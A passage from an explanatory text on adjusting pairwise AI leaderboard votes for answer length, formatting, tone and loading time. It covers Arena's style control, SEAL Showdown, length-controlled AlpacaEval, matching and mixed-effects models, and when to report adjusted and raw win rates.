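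LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this method on Chatbot Arena, which is now called Arena. It measures the length of each answer in tokens and counts its headings, bold passages and list items. For each feature $f$, the difference is:

$$z = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_B - f_A}{f_B + f_A}\right)$$

The bus reports have 4,000 and 1,500 words, so the fraction is 2,500 / 5,500, or 0.45. Dividing by the total makes the measure relative, so a 20-token difference gives a fraction of 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. Normalising usually means dividing by the standard deviation of the fraction across all votes, so that one unit is a typical difference. If the standard deviation were 0.25, the bus reports would differ by 1.8 units.

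The formula works less well for features that one report lacks. A report with one heading and a report with 40 headings both get a fraction of 1 against a report with none.

To fit the model, the researcher gives each vote a row of numbers. The system on the left gets +1, the system on the right gets −1, and every other system gets 0. These three invented votes use length as the only style feature:

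| Left | Right | A | B | C | Length difference | Left wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1.8 | 1 |
| C | B | 0 | −1 | +1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| A | C | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1.1 | 1 |

A logistic regression then finds the strengths and style coefficients that make the actual votes most likely. It does this by minimising the average penalty, where the penalty for each vote is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result. If the model gives B a 61% chance, the penalty is 0.49 when B wins and 0.94 when B loses.

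Zhao and colleagues include ties by entering every SciArena vote twice and counting a tie once as a win for each side. In very small samples, a system may win all its comparisons, which leaves it with no finite best-fitting strength. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil handle this in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* by adding a penalty for large coefficients.

With only two systems and one feature, regression gives almost the same result as stratification. If the length difference is coded as +1 when B's report is longer and −1 when it is shorter, the 200 votes above give $\beta_B - \beta_A = 0.107$ and $\gamma = 0.512$. Setting the length difference to zero gives B a win rate of 52.7%, compared with 52.5% from equal weighting.

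The model includes a separate strength term for each system, so the length coefficient depends mainly on how results vary from one question to the next. Suppose system B usually writes 2.5 times as much as system A, but on some questions it writes only 1.5 times as much and wins less often. The regression will attribute the drop in wins to length, even if B wrote less on those questions because it found less to report.

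### Reading the coefficients

When two systems are equally strong, an answer one unit longer than its opponent's wins 53.5% of the time with SciArena's length coefficient of 0.141, 56.2% with Chatbot Arena's 0.25, and 58.2% with Search Arena's 0.33. The effect is smaller when one system is much stronger. If the stronger system would win 80% of the time at equal length, being one unit longer raises that to 83.7% with a coefficient of 0.25.

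Comparing coefficients from different sites only makes sense if their features are on the same scale. Suppose raters on two sites respond to length in the same way, but the standard deviation of the length fraction is 0.1 on one site and 0.3 on the other. If each site's length feature is divided by its own standard deviation, the second site's coefficient will be three times as large because its answers vary more in length. This could explain part of the gap between SciArena and Search Arena, because SciArena's answers may vary less in length.

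A researcher can avoid this problem by calculating the predicted win rate for the same pair of lengths on each site. When one answer is twice as long as the other, the fraction is always one third. The predicted win rate is then 58.3% for a coefficient of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and also for a coefficient of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

A single site may need more than one length coefficient. On Search Arena, Miroyan and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.156 for requests to look up a fact, less than half the overall figure. Answers to those requests averaged 168 words, compared with 393 for requests for analysis. Using the overall coefficient for factual questions would penalize the longer answer too much.

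### Arena's style control since 2024

LMSYS developed style control partly because some rankings looked wrong. Small models such as GPT-4o mini ranked high, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. The table shows how some ranks changed.

| Model | Original rank | Length adjusted | Formatting adjusted | Both adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
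| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models fell in the ranking, both Claude models rose, and the top model stayed where it was. How far a model moved depended on which features the statistical adjustment included. Claude 3 Opus could rank 8th, 10th or 14th, so an analyst who chose the features after seeing the ranks would have a lot of influence over the result.

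In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, also adjusted for the number of emojis and the tone of each answer. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted the answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the adjusted ranking, and Claude 3.7, which had a more neutral tone, rose.

| Feature | 2024, formatting only | 2024, length and formatting | 2025, with tone and emojis |
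|---|---|---|---|
| Length | – | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Headings | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Bold text | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 |

Length has by far the largest coefficient. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the model includes length, which suggests that the higher figure partly reflected the length of the answers that contained lists. The coefficient for emojis is practically zero (−0.004).

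Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but this win rate does not account for length or for which models wrote the answers. In the regression, the coefficients for tone were small, at 0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral. Very negative answers also beat negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users had asked for insults.

Arena's default text ranking still used style control in October 2026, according to LLM Reference, a website that tracks benchmark scores. For search, Arena made the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking the default in August 2025, after noticing that style had different effects there, and kept it while it studied the difference, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The changelog lists no return to the style-controlled default by late October 2026. Deep-research reports are more like search answers than ordinary chat,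 so Arena's coefficients for chat are a poor basis for adjusting them.

Arena has since used the same technique for biases unrelated to style. In May 2026 it began counting votes from users who were chatting with one model when the site switched them to a comparison. These users favoured the answer on the left, and favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each bias.

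LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes a public software package that contains the ranking code and an example of style control. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy page updated in April 2026, commits Arena to logging changes in method and releasing part of the data, but it sets no rule for when a leaderboard should use style control.

### Loading time in SEAL Showdown

The data company Scale AI runs a similar ranking in its chat application, where users sometimes see a second model's answer next to the one from the model they are using. Its *SEAL Showdown* (2025) reports that answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their opponents won 20% of the time, while answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. The remaining comparisons were mostly losses, with some ties.

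Its statistical model includes differences in length, Markdown formatting and loading time. It also accounts for a preference for one side of the screen and for whether the user was already talking to the AI model. After all the adjustments, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. Adjusting for length alone produced both changes.

Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may have taken the wait as a sign of careful thought, but warns that the association could also arise because slower models give better answers to some questions. Adjusting for loading time alone moved a version of Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second to seventh, though it ranked third after all the adjustments.

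Deep-research systems can take many minutes, so this effect could be larger for them. Researchers can avoid it by generating all the reports in advance and showing both reports in a pair at once. They then don't have to include a loading-time term or decide whether a slow system deserves credit for the extra work.

Scale AI describes using the difference in tokens, whereas Arena divides that difference by the total. In Scale AI's method, a gap of 500 tokens therefore counts the same between two short answers as between two long reports. Its per-token coefficient can't be compared directly with Arena's, even if users on both sites respond to length in the same way.

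### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues had used regression to adjust for length earlier in 2024, but with an automatic judge. Their length-controlled version of AlpacaEval fits a regression to the judge's choices, with a term for the difference in length between two answers. It then sets that term to zero to predict the model's win rate if the answers were equally long.

LMSYS describes the length term as the difference in length divided by its standard deviation, then passed through tanh, which flattens large values. A difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, and a difference of three counts as 0.995. When one answer is already much longer than the other, lengthening it further barely changes the term. This could suit human readers too, since the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study seemed to respond more to which document was longer than to how much longer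 it was. But the coefficients describe a language model's preferences, so they can't be used to correct human votes.

### Matching, and a case where the methods disagree

Researchers can also match reports after voting, by calculating the win rate only from pairs of similar length. Unlike regression, this requires no assumption about how preference changes with length, but a stricter limit on the difference in length leaves fewer votes to analyze.

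*RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used both matching and regression on the same reports and got different results. Ten AI research agents wrote reports on 98 Chinese financial topics, and two language models judged how completely each report covered the analyses that experts usually include. No people voted, so the results are about the statistical methods, not human preferences.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the longest reports and had the highest average score from both judges. The main judge's scores rose by about 6.4 points out of 100 with each doubling of length. Claude still ranked first with both judges after a regression adjusted for length. But among pairs of reports within 20% of each other in length, Claude won 52%, GLM-5.3 won 60%, and Doubao won 54%. The order of these three win rates is uncertain.

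The regression used all 980 reports and assumed the same slope for every agent. Matching used 1,607 pairs, about 36% of those available. Because Claude usually wrote the most, its matched pairs probably included many of its shorter reports and many of the other agents' longer ones. If agents write more when they find more, matching would compare some of Claude's weaker reports with some of the other agents' best.

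The agents may also have faced different opponents after matching. Claude's reports could have been compared mostly with other long reports, and GLM's with a wider mix. A win rate of 52% against strong opponents may be better than 60% against average ones. The researcher could check this by listing each agent's matched opponents, or by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the matched pairs.

Wang and colleagues do not treat either result as the correct ranking. Claude keeps its lead if its longer reports follow the same slope as the other systems' reports, but the lead is much less certain in direct comparisons at similar length.

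### Mixed-effects models

The methods above ignore the correlation between votes by the same rater or on the same question. A mixed-effects model accounts for it by adding a term for each rater and each question:

$$\log\text{-odds that } B \text{ wins} = \beta_B - \beta_A + \gamma \cdot z + u_{\text{rater}} + v_{\text{question}}$$

The term $u$ is a rater's personal leaning towards B, and $v$ is the advantage that a question gives B. The model assumes that $u$ and $v$ each follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and it estimates their standard deviations. If the standard deviation of $u$ is 0.45, a rater one standard deviation above the average would choose B 61% of the time when the average rater would choose it half the time.

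This assumption keeps a few votes from having too much influence on the model's estimates. Suppose a rater judges five pairs from two equally good systems and chooses B every time. Those votes alone would suggest that the rater always prefers B. With a standard deviation of 0.45, the model estimates that the rater would choose B about 60% of the time.

Wang and colleagues instead used fixed effects, which give each agent and each topic its own coefficient without assuming that the coefficients follow a bell curve. This works well when every agent writes on every topic. In a human study with 100 raters who each vote five times, fixed effects would add 100 coefficients, each estimated from very little data. Mixed effects are usually better in that case, and Hou and colleagues used them in their study of citations.

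A mixed-effects model can also let the length coefficient vary between raters. The average might be 0.25, with some raters close to zero and others at 0.5. This matters if a few raters account for most of the length bias. But estimating the variation well requires many votes per rater, and a study of long reports may have only five or ten.

Mixed effects give more realistic intervals, but they don't determine what length represents. If B's longer reports contain more findings, a model that accounts perfectly for raters and questions can still attribute the effect of those findings to length.

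### How an adjustment can go wrong

Adjusting for length can also remove real differences in quality. Suppose raters care only about findings, and the longer report in each pair always has more findings and wins 65% of the time. If system B writes the longer report in 80% of pairs, it wins 59% of all comparisons. Giving equal weight to the pairs where B's report is longer and the pairs where it is shorter changes B's win rate to (65 + 35) / 2 = 50%. This removes B's entire lead, even though the lead came from having more findings.

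LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer but may also make it more accurate.

*RubricAtlas* partly tests whether length alone raises scores. Based on the main judge's length slope, a report with 40% more text should score 3.1 points higher. When the researchers lengthened 30 reports by 40% with irrelevant text, the estimated gain was only 1.1 points (interval −0.9 to 3.2). Repeating existing paragraphs gave an estimated gain of 0.5 points (−1.3 to 2.5). The slope therefore probably reflects useful content as well as length, and subtracting all of it would penalise reports for that content. The test did not include on-topic padding, which might have fooled the judges more easily.

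Leaving a feature out of the model causes the opposite error. Before 2025, Arena's model had no term for tone, so a system could get a higher strength estimate for being cheerful. None of the four original features counts tables, opening summaries or citations. If raters like B's tables, a model with only those four features will include most of that preference in its estimate of B's strength.

Sometimes too few comparisons reverse the usual order of length. If B's report were longer in 190 of 200 pairs, only ten votes would show how B does when it writes less. With the same win rates of 65% and 40%, equal weighting would still give 52.5%, but the interval would run from about 37% to 68%. Yang and colleagues had this problem with their legal documents, so they produced new versions instead of relying on an adjustment.

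When a study compares many systems, a regression can estimate the length coefficient from other pairs and apply it to A and B. The interval will look narrower, but only because the model assumes that length affects people's preferences the same way for every system. That assumption is doubtful if B's extra words are mostly evidence and another system's are mostly repetition.

The model can also assume the wrong relationship between length and preference. Readers might prefer 2,000 words to 1,000 but get tired by 5,000. A straight line fitted to these comparisons could be almost flat, and the analyst would conclude that length hardly matters. Arena's fraction also treats 3,000 words against 1,500 the same as 300 against 150, although only the first difference adds six minutes of reading. Plotting the win rate for several ranges of length would reveal the worst of these errors. The analyst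 could then use a curve, or a separate coefficient for each type of question.

The separate effects of correlated features are hard to estimate. If long reports always have more headings, coefficients of 0.25 for length and 0.03 for headings may fit the votes about as well as 0.03 for length and 0.25 for headings. The adjusted ranking may hardly change, since the total is the same, but there would be little support for a claim that readers care about length and not headings.

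### When to report both results

Defenders of style control can reply that not adjusting for length is also a choice. A raw ranking counts votes won by padding as part of a system's strength, which gives developers who train their models to do well on it a reason to make answers longer. LMSYS calls its adjusted ranking a first step and presents it alongside the original, so readers can see how much the ranking depends on style.

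Adjustment also lets a system keep the part of its lead that length doesn't explain. Suppose that between equally strong systems, a report twice as long as its opponent wins 58% of the time, but B wins 68% of the time when it writes twice as much as A. After adjustment, B's win rate at equal length is still about 61%. B would lose its entire lead only if its longer reports won no more than 58% of the time.

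This is a good reply to the claim that adjustment removes all the quality that comes with length. It is less convincing if every system writes more when it finds more, because the 58% then already includes the value of those findings. Agreement with users' impressions of Claude is not conclusive either, because LMSYS set out to explain rankings that seemed wrong, and some of those impressions may have been mistaken.

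Reporting both results is enough when they lead to the same decision. If B wins 60% before adjustment and 58% after, and both intervals are well above 50%, the exact value of the length coefficient hardly matters. Reporting both is also enough when the raw result answers the question and the adjusted one only helps to explain it. The transport office will receive B's reports at their usual length, so it can choose B based on the raw 60% and treat the adjusted 52.5% as a reason to try asking for shorter reports.

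The researcher should choose the features and the formula before seeing the results, and publish the following with the two win rates:

- the intervals for both win rates
- the coefficients and the scale of each feature
- the number of pairs in which each system had the longer report
- the win rate in each of those groups

If the adjustment reduces B's clear lead to 52.5%, the win rates before and after adjustment are not enough to support a developer's claim that B does better research. Voters may have preferred B for its padding or for its findings, and another regression on the same votes is unlikely to show which. The developer would need to collect new votes on reports written to the same length, or separately check what B's extra words contain.
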